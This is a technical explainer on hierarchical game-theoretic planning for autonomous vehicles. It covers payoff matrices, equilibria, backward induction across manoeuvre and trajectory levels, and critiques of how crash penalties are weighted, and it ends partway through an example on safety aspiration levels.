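# Hierarchical Games Between Autonomous Vehicles and Other Road Users: How Planned Trajectories Are Valued and Actions Chosen

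## Traffic encounters as games: the basic ideas

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide as well. Road traffic is full of such decisions. A driver who wants to turn right into a stream of cars has to judge whether the next car will slow down, while the driver of that car has to judge whether someone is about to pull out. An autonomous vehicle (AV), which plans and drives without a human driver, faces the same problem with the people around it. Researchers have modelled traffic encounters as games for several decades, first to describe human drivers and more recently to plan what an AV should do. In a hierarchical game, each road user first chooses a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a trajectory, which is the path and speed used to carry out the manoeuvre.

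### Why fixed forecasts fail

Most AV software forecasts where every other road user will go, then plans a path that stays clear of those forecasts. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes these forecasts as "unalterable moving obstacles". But real drivers alter their movements, partly in response to the AV. *Deep Structured Reactive Planning* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an intersection where another vehicle will yield if the AV goes first and will go first if the AV yields. The right forecast therefore depends on the decision it is supposed to inform.

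The best-known consequence is the freezing robot problem, which Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, analysed for robots among pedestrians. A robot forecasts each person's path separately, and the further ahead it forecasts, the larger the area in which each person might be. These areas soon cover all the floor in front of the robot. No path looks safe, so it stops or makes needless detours. Trautman showed that a planner would still freeze in some crowds even with a perfect forecast of every person's path. When people walk shoulder to shoulder, their paths leave no gap, although they would make room for the robot if it kept moving forward. In 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner without a model of this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's best cooperative planner. That ratio may not hold for cars at junctions, which move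 faster and in a very different setting, but the argument about gaps does not depend on speed.

In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for driving and measure the effect. Their planner starts from five candidate plans for the AV and forecasts how the surrounding vehicles would react to each. Replacing these predictions with fixed forecasts, which ignored the AV's plan, lowered the planner's overall score from 89.1 to 84.7 in 30 simulated lane changes. The drop came mainly from slower progress along the route, a sign of excessive caution, while the collision record did not change. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, the replacement raised the score by only 0.14 points. Fixed forecasts are thus a reasonable shortcut where vehicles interact little.

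Methods that treat other road users as part of the environment also have practical advantages. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that these methods need less computation and simpler training. They also match the information an AV has, since it cannot observe anyone's intentions and has to infer them from movement and context.

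An AV can also err in the opposite direction, by being too aggressive. Some planners assume that a human driver will treat the AV's future trajectory as fixed and adapt to it, so the AV can pick whichever trajectory draws the most convenient reaction. Fisac and colleagues found that this can make an AV undesirably aggressive, because real drivers cannot see a plan several seconds long and may try to influence the AV too. They give the example of a driver who tries to overtake another and cut in just before a truck. The driver being overtaken can brake to make room, or accelerate to close the gap and deter the other driver. Each driver's sensible choice depends on the other's, and a game represents that dependence directly.

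### A right turn as a game

A game in its simplest form, the normal form, consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility for each player at every combination of actions. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player, all things considered, including safety, progress, and comfort. If player i takes action aᵢ and everyone else takes actions a₋ᵢ, player i receives utility uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). Each player chooses once, without first seeing the others' choices.

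Sarkar's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, illustrates the form with two cars. One is turning right onto a road, and the other is driving straight along that road. The turning car can stop before the line, make a rolling stop (slow down without fully stopping) or proceed with the turn. The straight-through car can speed up, slow down or maintain its speed. Each cell below lists the turning car's utility first.

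| Turning car | Speed up | Slow down | Maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | turning 0.6, straight 0.75 | turning 0, straight 0.1 | turning 0.2, straight 0.5 |
| **Rolling stop** | turning 0.4, straight 0.5 | turning 0.75, straight 0.2 | turning 0.5, straight 0.3 |
| **Proceed** | turning −1, straight −1 | turning 1, straight 0.2 | turning −1, straight −0.1 |

Sarkar chose the utilities, which run from −1 to 1, as examples and did not measure them on real drivers, but their pattern is familiar. The turning car gains most by proceeding in front of a car that slows down, and both cars get the worst possible result if one proceeds while the other speeds up.

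A pure strategy is a definite choice of action, such as "stop". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as stopping with probability 0.9 and proceeding with probability 0.1. When players use mixed strategies, each player's expected utility is the average of that player's utilities across the cells, weighted by the probability of each cell.

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest utility, given the other players' actions. In each column, the turning car's best response is the row with the highest first number.

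- Against speed up, the options give 0.6, 0.4 and −1, so the best response is to stop.
- Against slow down, they give 0, 0.75 and 1, so it is to proceed.
- Against maintain, they give 0.2, 0.5 and −1, so it is a rolling stop.

For the straight-through car, one reads along each row and compares the second numbers.

- Against stop, the options give 0.75, 0.1 and 0.5, so the best response is to speed up.
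- Against a rolling stop, they give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so it is again to speed up.
- Against proceed, they give −1, 0.2 and −0.1, so it is to slow down.

Neither car has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the other does. If one did, its driver could ignore the other car. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, observe that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic, which is why researchers studying driving usually look for an equilibrium instead.

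In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by deviating alone. Two cells of the matrix are equilibria. In (stop, speed up), stopping is the best response to a car that speeds up, and speeding up is the best response to a car that stops. The same holds in (proceed, slow down), where the straight-through car gives way instead. The combination (rolling stop, maintain) is not an equilibrium because, although the turning car has no reason to change, the straight-through car could raise its utility from 0.3 to 0.5 by speeding up.

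In both equilibria, one car goes and the other waits, but the drivers prefer different ones. The turning car gets 1 if it goes first and 0.6 if it waits; the straight-through car gets 0.75 if it goes first and 0.2 if it slows down. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium they will choose. If each driver acts on the one they prefer, the result is (proceed, speed up), with −1 for both. If each defers to the other, the result is (stop, slow down), with payoffs of 0 and 0.1. The same difficulty arises in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each must swerve or hold course. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) discusses a version that a pedestrian and an AV play in a series of small steps. The motive is again freezing, since an AV that yields to every pedestrian may make little or no progress.

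The matrix has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Suppose the straight-through car slows down with probability 6/7 and maintains its speed with probability 1/7. The turning car then expects 5/7, about 0.71, from either a rolling stop or proceeding, and only 0.03 from stopping, so it gains nothing by changing how it mixes the first two actions. If it makes a rolling stop with probability 3/4 and proceeds with probability 1/4, the straight-through car expects 0.2 from slowing down, 0.2 from maintaining its speed and 0.125 from speeding up, so it has no reason to change either. However, on average once in 28 encounters, the turning car will proceed while the other car maintains its speed, and will receive −1. An equilibrium ensures only that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and safety still depends on the utilities and on chance.

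Mixed strategies have been used to model real traffic. Kita modeled merging and giving way with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, and estimated the utilities from video of a Japanese highway. Sarkar counts this study among the first to apply game theory to human driving.

One way to choose between the equilibria is to let somebody go first. In a Stackelberg game a leader commits to an action, and a follower sees it and gives a best response. The leader knows this and chooses accordingly. Suppose that the straight-through car leads, as it might if both drivers accept that it has right of way, the priority that traffic rules give one road user at a point of conflict. Its driver can work through the three options:

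- If it speeds up, the turning car stops, and the leader gets 0.75.
- If it slows down, the turning car proceeds, and the leader gets 0.2.
- If it maintains its speed, the turning car makes a rolling stop, and the leader gets 0.3.

The leader speeds up and the follower stops, which gives (stop, speed up), the Nash equilibrium that the straight-through driver prefers. This removes the ambiguity, but only because both drivers knew and agreed on the roles before they met, which real drivers may not do.

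Nash and Stackelberg are two solution concepts, which are rules for predicting or recommending what the players in a game do. Later sections use the same matrix to compare them with optimistic, cautious and noisy choice rules, and to show what happens when the cars swap roles or disagree about them.

### Manoeuvres, trajectories and replanning

The actions in the matrix are all manoeuvres. They do not specify how hard the driver presses the pedal to "speed up", or how wide the car swings and how fast it takes the corner when it "proceeds". Psychologists who study driving have long separated these layers of choice. The most influential scheme, the Michon hierarchy, named after the psychologist John Michon, has three levels. Sarkar compares it with the planning software of a typical AV, which divides the task similarly. The time scales below follow *Real-life study of the accuracy of tools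 for assessing fitness to drive*, a protocol for assessing people who return to driving after a brain injury.

| Michon's level | Time scale | What the driver settles | Rough counterpart in an AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Minutes or hours | The route and general speed | Mission or route planner |
| Tactical | Seconds | Manoeuvres, such as waiting or turning | Behaviour planner |
| Operational | Milliseconds | Steering, braking and acceleration | Trajectory planner and vehicle controller |

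Michon uses "strategic" to describe planning a journey, whereas game theorists use it to describe reasoning about how other people will respond. The encounters game theorists study are mostly at Michon's tactical and operational levels.

There are two reasons to model these levels separately. The first is psychological, since drivers weigh risk differently at each level. Someone may care a great deal about whether to wait for an oncoming car but hardly at all about which of several similar paths to follow afterwards. The second is the amount of computation. If each manoeuvre in the right-turn game had ten possible trajectories, a single matrix of all trajectories would have 30 rows and 30 columns, or 900 cells instead of nine. A third road user with as many options would bring the total to 27,000. A hierarchical game keeps the small matrix of manoeuvres on top and places a separate game of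 trajectories beneath each of its cells.

Both human drivers and AVs also revise their choices. Engineers build this into AVs as receding-horizon planning, which Sarkar calls moving-horizon planning. The AV plans over a fixed span of time, say five seconds, and begins to carry out the plan. After a much shorter interval, perhaps one second, it discards the rest, observes where everyone is now and plans again. A game-theoretic planner sets up a new game each time. If the straight-through car has begun to brake, the next matrix will contain different numbers, and proceeding may now be the better action.

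No planner can model every way other road users might react to it, so *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) recommends replanning frequently, which lets the planner keep adapting to whatever it failed to model. This works as long as the errors stay small relative to the pace of replanning.

Replanning does not replace a model of interaction, however, because it corrects a forecast after other people have reacted, while a merge into dense traffic requires the AV to count on a reaction that has not happened yet. An AV that sees no gap, and forecasts that nobody will open one, can replan many times a second and reach the same conclusion each time. In lane-change tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, the planner kept updating its plan as the simulated traffic moved, but forecasts that ignored its own influence on that traffic still slowed it down.

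## The two-stage game and how it is solved backwards

The idea of a hierarchical game for driving comes from the AV planner of Fisac and colleagues. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, gave the idea a general definition so that they could compare many versions of the game with recordings of human drivers. Their hierarchical game consists of:

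- N agents, numbered i = 1 to N, who are the road users in the encounter.
- K levels of action. For traffic K is 2, with manoeuvres at level 1 and trajectories at level 2.
- A set of actions for each agent at each level. Agent i has the manoeuvres Aᵢ₁ and the trajectories Aᵢ₂.
- A function fᵢ₁ for each agent, which takes the agent's current state, such as its position and speed, and returns the manoeuvres open to it.
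- A function fᵢ₂ for each agent, which takes the manoeuvre that this agent has chosen and returns the trajectories that carry it out. With more than two levels there is a further function for each level, which takes all of the agent's own choices so far.
- A utility function uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for each agent, where sᵢ is the agent's own strategy and s₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's.

A strategy is a pair, sᵢ = (aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂), made up of one manoeuvre and one trajectory that fits it.

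A turning car can follow another car into the intersection only if there is one in front of it, so fᵢ₁ leaves out that option when nobody is ahead. The function fᵢ₂ mostly limits speed. In an example from Sarkar, a car that chooses to slow down may use only trajectories that end at a speed lower than its current speed, but no lower than it can physically reach in the time available.

Sarkar and Czarnecki start a new game every second, with trajectories that reach five seconds ahead.

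### Two trees

A game tree shows the choices in a game as branches. Each point where a player chooses is a node, and each end point has a leaf utility for every player. An information set is a group of nodes that the player about to move cannot tell apart, so that player must take the same action at all of them. The general definition does not specify the information sets, and Sarkar and Czarnecki draw two trees with different ones.

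One game tree represents a lane change, based on the work of Fisac and colleagues. The AV moves first. It chooses whether to stay in its lane or merge into the next one, where a human is driving, and then picks a trajectory from a continuous range. The human sees both choices, decides whether to speed up or slow down, and picks a matching trajectory. Every information set contains a single node, because each player knows all the earlier moves when choosing. This makes the lane change a Stackelberg game with the AV as leader. The AV has already chosen its trajectory by the time the human speeds up to close the gap, so speeding up can deter a merge only if the AV foresees it.

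This tree assumes that the human can see the AV's whole trajectory before moving. Fisac and colleagues criticise this assumption in other planners. In the long-range part of their own planner, the human responds only to the AV's action in the current half-second step.

The other tree shows a right turn on red. The AV can turn or wait. A human driver, approaching from the left on the road that the AV wants to join, can slow down or keep going. The human doesn't see the AV's choice, even though it is at the top of the tree.

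| Choice | What the road user knows | What the road user does not know |
|---|---|---|
| AV's manoeuvre | The current traffic situation | What the human will do |
| Human's manoeuvre | The current traffic situation | Whether the AV has chosen to turn or to wait |
| AV's trajectory | Its own manoeuvre | The human's manoeuvre |
| Human's trajectory | Their own manoeuvre | The AV's manoeuvre and trajectory |

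Since neither driver learns anything about the other's choices before the end, the order of moves in the tree makes no difference. The game is equivalent to one matrix in normal form, where each row is a manoeuvre and trajectory for the AV and each column is a manoeuvre and trajectory for the human.

### The backward algorithm

Backward induction solves a game from its last choices to its first, replacing each solved part with its value. Sarkar illustrates it with a version of the right turn in which every move is visible. The straight-through car either slows down or maintains its speed, the turning car responds, and the straight-through car then chooses again.

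The calculation begins with that last choice. If the straight-through car maintained its speed at the start and the turning car proceeded anyway, the straight-through car does best to slow down, which gives it −0.5 instead of −1. If it slowed down at the start and the turning car proceeded, it does best to maintain its speed from then on, which gives it 0 instead of −0.5. The turning car can predict these responses, and in both cases it does best to proceed, which gives it 0.8. The straight-through car therefore gets −0.5 if it maintains its speed at the start and 0 if it slows down, so it slows down.

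Sarkar and Czarnecki apply the same procedure to levels of action. In the right-turn tree, the trajectory level starts at four nodes, which they call level roots. There is one for each pair of manoeuvres: (turn, slow), (turn, keep going), (wait, slow) and (wait, keep going).

1. At each level root, take the pair of manoeuvres that leads there and use the functions fᵢ₂ to list the trajectories that each road user can still choose.
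2. Treat these trajectories as a game of their own, in which everyone chooses at once. Fill in the leaf utilities, which combine safety and progress, and solve this trajectory game.
3. Pass the payoffs of the solution up to the pair of manoeuvres. They are its cell value.
4. Put the cell values into a small matrix, which is the manoeuvre game, and solve that.

The result is a manoeuvre for each road user and the trajectories that solve the trajectory game for that combination of manoeuvres. If a trajectory game has several solutions, each may give its cell a different value, so the algorithm has to keep them all and solve the manoeuvre game again for each.

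The method saves the most computation because the two levels may use different solution concepts. Finding a pure Nash equilibrium in the full matrix takes, in the worst case, time that grows with the square of the matrix's size. Sarkar therefore suggests rules that need less computation for the trajectory games, such as choosing the trajectory with the best worst-case outcome, and keeps Nash equilibrium for the small manoeuvre game. Human drivers can also predict how somebody will respond to a handful of manoeuvres far more easily than to an infinite number of trajectories.

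### The resemblance to subgame perfection

A subgame is a part of a game that the players could play on its own. It starts at a single node that the player moving there can identify with certainty, includes everything that follows, and splits no information set. A combination of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats, such as a driver's threat to keep accelerating towards a car that has already pulled out.

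Suppose two drivers chose their manoeuvres at the same moment, saw each other's choice, and then chose trajectories. Ozdaglar (2010), in *Extensive Form Games*, calls this a multi-stage game with observed actions, in which players may move simultaneously within a stage but know everything that happened in earlier stages. Each trajectory game would be a subgame. If the backward algorithm used Nash equilibrium at both levels, it would find subgame-perfect equilibria.

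In the right turn on red, the drivers do not see each other's manoeuvres. When the AV is about to choose a trajectory at the node (turn, slow), it cannot tell this node from (turn, keep going), so any subgame that contains one must contain the other. The human, having chosen to slow down, cannot tell (turn, slow) from (wait, slow), which brings in a third node. The AV, having waited, cannot tell (wait, slow) from (wait, keep going), which brings in the fourth. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) explains that a part of the tree starting from one node usually includes only some of the nodes in an information set. It therefore defines a subgame more broadly, as a group of trees that includes every node the players might confuse with one another. Even under this definition, none of the four trajectory games in the right turn is a subgame on its own.

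Sarkar and Czarnecki accept that their trajectory games are not subgames, so they do not call the result subgame perfect. They argue that backward induction still works because the functions fᵢ₂ remove every strategy in which a trajectory does not follow from the manoeuvre before it. A driver cannot decide to slow down and then choose a trajectory that speeds up, and all the players know this. In their view, this breaks up the information sets that connect one trajectory game to another.

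Sarkar later specified that the AV may solve (turn, slow) and (turn, keep going) separately only if it is guaranteed never to end up in one after solving the other and following that solution. According to Sarkar, the functions provide that guarantee.

### A counterexample

The AV's function takes the AV's own manoeuvre and returns the trajectories that fit it. Both nodes follow from the AV's decision to turn and differ only in what the human has chosen, so the function returns the same list at each. The human's function ensures that a human who has chosen to slow down will use a slowing trajectory, but the AV cannot tell from it whether the human has made that choice.

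An example with invented numbers shows that this can change the answer. The AV has one trajectory for turning and one for waiting. The human can brake hard, brake lightly or keep speed, and the first two are both trajectories of the manoeuvre "slow". Each cell lists the AV's payoff first.

| AV | Brake hard (slow) | Brake lightly (slow) | Keep speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turn** | 0.5, 0.3 | −0.2, −0.1 | −1, −1 |
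| **Wait** | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The backward algorithm starts with the trajectory games. Under (turn, slow), the human prefers braking hard, for 0.3, to braking lightly, for −0.1, so the cell value is (0.5, 0.3). Under (wait, slow), the human prefers to brake lightly, and the cell value is (0.1, 0.2). The other two pairs leave nothing to choose. This gives the manoeuvre game:

| AV | Slow | Keep speed |
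|---|---|---|
| **Turn** | 0.5, 0.3 | −1, −1 |
| **Wait** | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The human does better by slowing down whatever the AV does. If the human slows down, the AV gets 0.5 by turning and 0.1 by waiting, so the only equilibrium of the manoeuvre game is (turn, slow). The human slows down by braking hard.

In the full matrix, however, the AV does better by waiting, whatever the human does: it gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 if the human brakes hard, 0.1 instead of −0.2 if the human brakes lightly, and 0.3 instead of −1 if the human keeps speed. Waiting is therefore a dominant strategy. The human's best response is to brake lightly, so in the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, the AV waits and the human brakes lightly, with payoffs of 0.1 for the AV and 0.2 for the human.

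The two methods give different payoffs to an AV that switches from turning to waiting. In the manoeuvre game, its payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.1 because the human also switches from hard to light braking. In the simultaneous game, the human cannot react to a choice they haven't seen, so they still brake hard and the AV's payoff rises to 0.6. (Turn, brake hard) is therefore not stable in the simultaneous game.

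Solving by levels thus has the human slow down, then brake hard if the AV turns and lightly if it waits. The formal definition doesn't allow this conditional plan, because it defines a strategy as one manoeuvre and one trajectory. Both players would be better off with the plan, with payoffs of 0.5 and 0.3, but an AV that relies on it and turns gets −0.2 if the human brakes lightly.

This result does not depend on using Nash equilibrium in the trajectory games. Because the AV has only one trajectory for each manoeuvre, the human's best trajectory in each cell is the same whether they consider the best case or the worst case.

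The disagreement depends on how the designer sorts trajectories into manoeuvres. If hard and light braking counted as two manoeuvres, each with one trajectory, the manoeuvre game would be the full matrix and the disagreement would disappear. Sarkar and Czarnecki partly do this by listing a normal and an aggressive version of each manoeuvre, where aggressive means accelerating or braking at 2 metres per second squared or more. In their simplest model, each manoeuvre has one representative trajectory, so there are no trajectory games to solve and the disagreement cannot arise.

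The underlying difficulty, familiar from research on poker, is that one part of a game sometimes cannot be solved alone, because its solution depends on what a player could have had in another part. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) demonstrates this with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can either sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails, or let player 2 guess how it landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is correct and gains a dollar if it is wrong. Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest. If the selling values of heads and tails are swapped, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing have not changed.

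One apparent remedy is to assume that the other player has followed a known plan, calculate each node's probability under that plan, and solve from there. An AV could do this with a forecast of the human's manoeuvre. Brown and Sandholm apply this to Coin Toss by assuming that player 1 lets player 2 guess more often after heads than after tails. Player 2 then always guesses heads, and player 1 can exploit this by allowing a guess only after tails. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still calls this approach "unsafe subgame solving". Unlike poker players, drivers do not have strictly opposed interests, so they have less reason to exploit a mistaken forecast. The AV would still do worse if the human simply behaved differently from the forecast.

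### When trajectories can adapt

The backward algorithm correctly solves a slightly different game, in which drivers recognise each other's manoeuvres in time to adjust their trajectories. How well it suits a real encounter depends on how early and reliably drivers recognise those manoeuvres.

In the invented example, suppose the human recognises a turn with probability p and then brakes hard, but otherwise brakes lightly. Turning gives the AV 0.5p − 0.2(1 − p) on average, and waiting gives it 0.1, so turning is better if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Now suppose instead that a human who fails to recognise the AV's manoeuvre keeps speed. Turning then gives 0.5p − (1 − p) on average, and waiting gives 0.1p + 0.3(1 − p), so turning is better only if p is above 13/17, or about 76%.

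These thresholds assume that the human's habits are fixed. A human who considers how reliable their observation is may respond differently. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first move removes the advantage of moving first. In the example, a human who is certain that the AV will turn will dismiss any sign of waiting as misperception and brake hard. The AV would then get 0.6 by waiting instead of 0.5 by turning, so a certain turn cannot be part of an equilibrium. The only pure equilibrium left is for the AV to wait and the human to brake lightly, as in the game without observation.

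Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion holds only for pure strategies. If the noise is small, there is always a mixed equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation. In the example, suppose the human reads the AV's manoeuvre correctly nine times out of ten. In one equilibrium, the AV turns with probability 0.9. The human always brakes hard when the AV seems to be turning, and does so about 74% of the time when it seems to be waiting. In almost 88% of encounters, the AV then turns and the human brakes hard, which is the outcome that solving by levels predicts.

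Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on 120 economics students. First movers chose whether to commit to the action that would favour them if the second mover saw it and gave a best response. Second movers received a signal of that choice with an error rate of 0%, 1% or 10%, depending on the group. By the fifth round, 19 of 20 first movers committed at the 1% error rate and 14 of 20 at the 10% rate, which supports van Damme and Hurkens's prediction. In the first round, though, only 7 of the 20 had committed at the 10% rate. The students learned over several rounds with known payoffs, whereas two drivers at a junction usually meet only once. The first round may therefore be the closer comparison for an unfamiliar kind of encounter, such as one with an AV.

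Frequent replanning makes recognition more useful, because the human does not have to commit to a whole trajectory before finding out what the AV is doing. If hard and light braking look similar in the first second, before the next game begins, the human loses little by choosing the wrong one.

The remaining distance limits this. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, and is 40 metres from the point where its path crosses the AV's. To stop before that point, it needs a steady deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared if it brakes immediately. If the driver takes one second to recognise the AV's turn and brake, the car needs 3.8, which is still comfortable. If the driver takes two seconds, it needs 8.2, which is close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. Replanning also helps the AV less once it has entered the other car's lane, because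 a planned turn is easier to abandon than a half-complete one.

The game can instead include the moment when the car recognizes the other road user's intent. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) does this for a car approaching a pedestrian in the middle of the road, who may continue to the right or turn back to the left. The car plans one trajectory for each possibility, but the steering and acceleration commands must be identical in both until a chosen branching time, when the pedestrian's intent is expected to become clear.

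If the branching time is immediate, the car gets a separate solution for each intent, much as the backward algorithm gets one for each pair of manoeuvres. It still has to act on one of them, and if the two intents are equally likely, it has a 50% chance of being on a collision course. If the branching time is at the end of the plan, the car needs a single trajectory that is safe in both cases, and it brakes sharply because both sides of the road seem blocked. With a branching time in between, it can move forward slowly while keeping both options open. Peters and colleagues update the probabilities at each replanning step and can also re-estimate the branching time. In their model, the car is unsure what the pedestrian wants but the pedestrian has no doubts about the car, whereas in a right turn on red, both drivers may be unsure.

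Full certainty after the branching time is also a strong assumption, and *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) keeps it. The intents of several road users are unlikely to become clear at the same moment. A driver turning right may see early that an approaching car is braking, but have to wait longer to see whether a pedestrian will step onto the crosswalk. With a single branching time, the driver must either commit before the pedestrian's intent is clear, which can be dangerous, or ignore what they already know about the car, which causes needless delay. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) instead uses several branching times, so the plan can divide each time another road user's intent becomes clear.

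## How a pair of manoeuvres gets its payoff

The backward algorithm starts at the leaves of the game tree, where every road user has settled on a trajectory. To give each leaf a utility, Sarkar and Czarnecki draw on traffic psychology, which distinguishes excitatory motives that push a driver forward, chiefly the wish to arrive, from inhibitory motives that hold the driver back, such as the wish to avoid a crash.

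### The utility of a leaf

A road user's utility at a leaf is a weighted sum:

u = 0.25 × gap term + 0.5 × pedestrian term + 0.25 × progress term

- The gap term is erf((d − d*)/(2σ)). The distance d is the smallest gap between the vehicles' trajectories, d* is the gap that drivers consider safe on average, and σ measures how much drivers differ about it. The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so the term is 0 at exactly the safe gap.
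- The pedestrian term is −1 if the trajectory fails to wait for a pedestrian who is on the crosswalk ahead, or who is nearby and has right of way. Otherwise it is 1.
- The progress term is min(L/100, 1), where L is the length of the trajectory in metres. A hundred metres is roughly the distance across the intersection in Waterloo, Canada, where Sarkar and Czarnecki recorded traffic.

The 2σ in the gap term comes from averaging over drivers. Each driver has a personal safe gap θ, normally distributed across drivers with mean d* and standard deviation σ. For one driver the term would be erf((d − θ)/(σ√2)). The average over all drivers is the same curve centred on d* and stretched by a factor of √2. In his thesis, Sarkar sets d* by the type of collision that would occur if the gap closed, such as side or rear-end.

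Suppose an AV's trajectory is 40 metres long, leaves a gap 1 metre longer than the safe one and conflicts with no pedestrian, and σ is 1 metre. The gap term is erf(0.5), or 0.52, the pedestrian term is 1 and the progress term is 0.4. The utility is 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4, which is about 0.73.

Pedestrians affect this game only through their term in the sum, not as players. Failing to wait for a pedestrian lowers the utility by 1. Moving from the worst possible gap to the best raises it by only 0.5, and moving from no progress to full progress raises it by 0.25. Waiting for pedestrians therefore works like an absolute rule, because a driver can't gain enough on the other terms to make up for the penalty. The utility has no comparable penalty for collisions between cars.

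### What a crash costs

The table shows the utility of several trajectories, all without a pedestrian conflict and with σ at 1 metre.

| Trajectory | Gap term | Progress term | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still, very wide gap | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 40 m, 1 m more than the safe gap | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 100 m, collision | −1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 40 m, 1 m less than the safe gap | −0.52 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
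| 40 m, collision | −1 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

A trajectory that makes full progress but includes a collision scores higher than a shorter one that passes a metre too close. The weighted sum limits the penalty for a crash because the gap term cannot fall below −1, however severe the collision.

At city speeds the cap rarely reverses a ranking in this way. A car has to average 72 kilometres per hour to cover 100 metres in the five seconds of the plan. At 50 kilometres per hour it covers 69 metres, and a collision then scores 0.42, below the 0.47 of the close pass. The cap is a bigger problem when outcomes are uncertain. A collision has a utility 0.5 lower than a very wide gap, so a 10% chance of that collision lowers expected utility by 0.05. Twenty metres of extra progress raise it by the same amount. A planner that maximised expected utility with these weights would therefore accept any risk of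 collision below 10% to gain 20 metres.

The progress term adds to the problem because it depends only on the length of the planned trajectory. A car that would hit another after 20 metres of a 100-metre trajectory still gets credit for all 100 metres. Counting progress only up to the point of impact would lower the utility of that collision from 0.5 to 0.3.

Sarkar and Czarnecki chose these utilities to describe how people drive, and they list better weights and traffic rules among future additions. The exact utility assigned to a crash may matter little for describing ordinary traffic, where almost nobody chooses a trajectory that ends in one, but it matters a great deal when an AV uses the same utilities to choose its own actions.

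### Putting safety first

The simplest remedy is a larger penalty. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) models each vehicle as a rectangle and adds a very large penalty if two rectangles come closer than a small threshold. It adds a smaller penalty at distances that are safe but uncomfortable.

A larger weight on a smooth gap term works less well. Suppose the safe gap is 6 metres and σ is 1 metre. The gap weight then has to be at least 2.1 times the progress weight for a collision with full progress to score below a stationary trajectory that is 1 metre too close. If the stationary trajectory is 3 metres too close, the ratio has to be about 30, because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat there. At that ratio, progress would hardly influence the choice between ordinary trajectories. Lee, Peters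 and Fridovich-Keil (2024) add in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that very unequal weights can also make the optimisation ill-conditioned, so small errors in the calculation have large effects on the result.

Designers can instead rank the objectives. In a lexicographic ordering, a road user compares two outcomes on the most important objective and considers the next one only if they tie. *Urban Driving Games with Lexicographic Preferences and Socially Efficient Nash Equilibria* (Zanardi, Mion and colleagues, 2021) ranks the shared objective of avoiding collisions above each driver's personal objectives. Each driver therefore prefers any trajectory without a collision to any trajectory with one, regardless of how much progress each makes.

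This structure also makes equilibria easier to find. If the drivers take turns improving their own trajectories, each change either reduces the shared collision cost or leaves it unchanged and reduces one driver's personal cost, so the drivers can never return to an earlier set of trajectories. Zanardi and colleagues show that solving a single optimisation problem for all the drivers together yields an equilibrium that is also efficient for the group. As Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, the argument requires each personal cost to depend only on the driver's own trajectory. This excludes, for example, annoyance at a car that cuts in. Even where equilibria exist, computing them can be slow. According to Miller and Mitra, in *Multi-agent motion planning using differential games with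 lexicographic preferences*, finding a best response generally requires solving a non-convex problem, and a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

A strict ranking that puts safety first works only as well as its definition of safety. If safety means the absence of a collision, missing another car by a centimetre is as safe as missing it by five metres, and the ranking then compares the two outcomes on progress. Measuring safety by the size of the gap instead makes any extra centimetre outweigh any amount of progress, so the car will wait as long as waiting widens the gap.

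*Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) avoids both results by using a threshold, each driver's safety aspiration level γ. An outcome's utility is its safety score if that score is γ or lower, and its progress score otherwise. In the paper's example, a car is about to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress.

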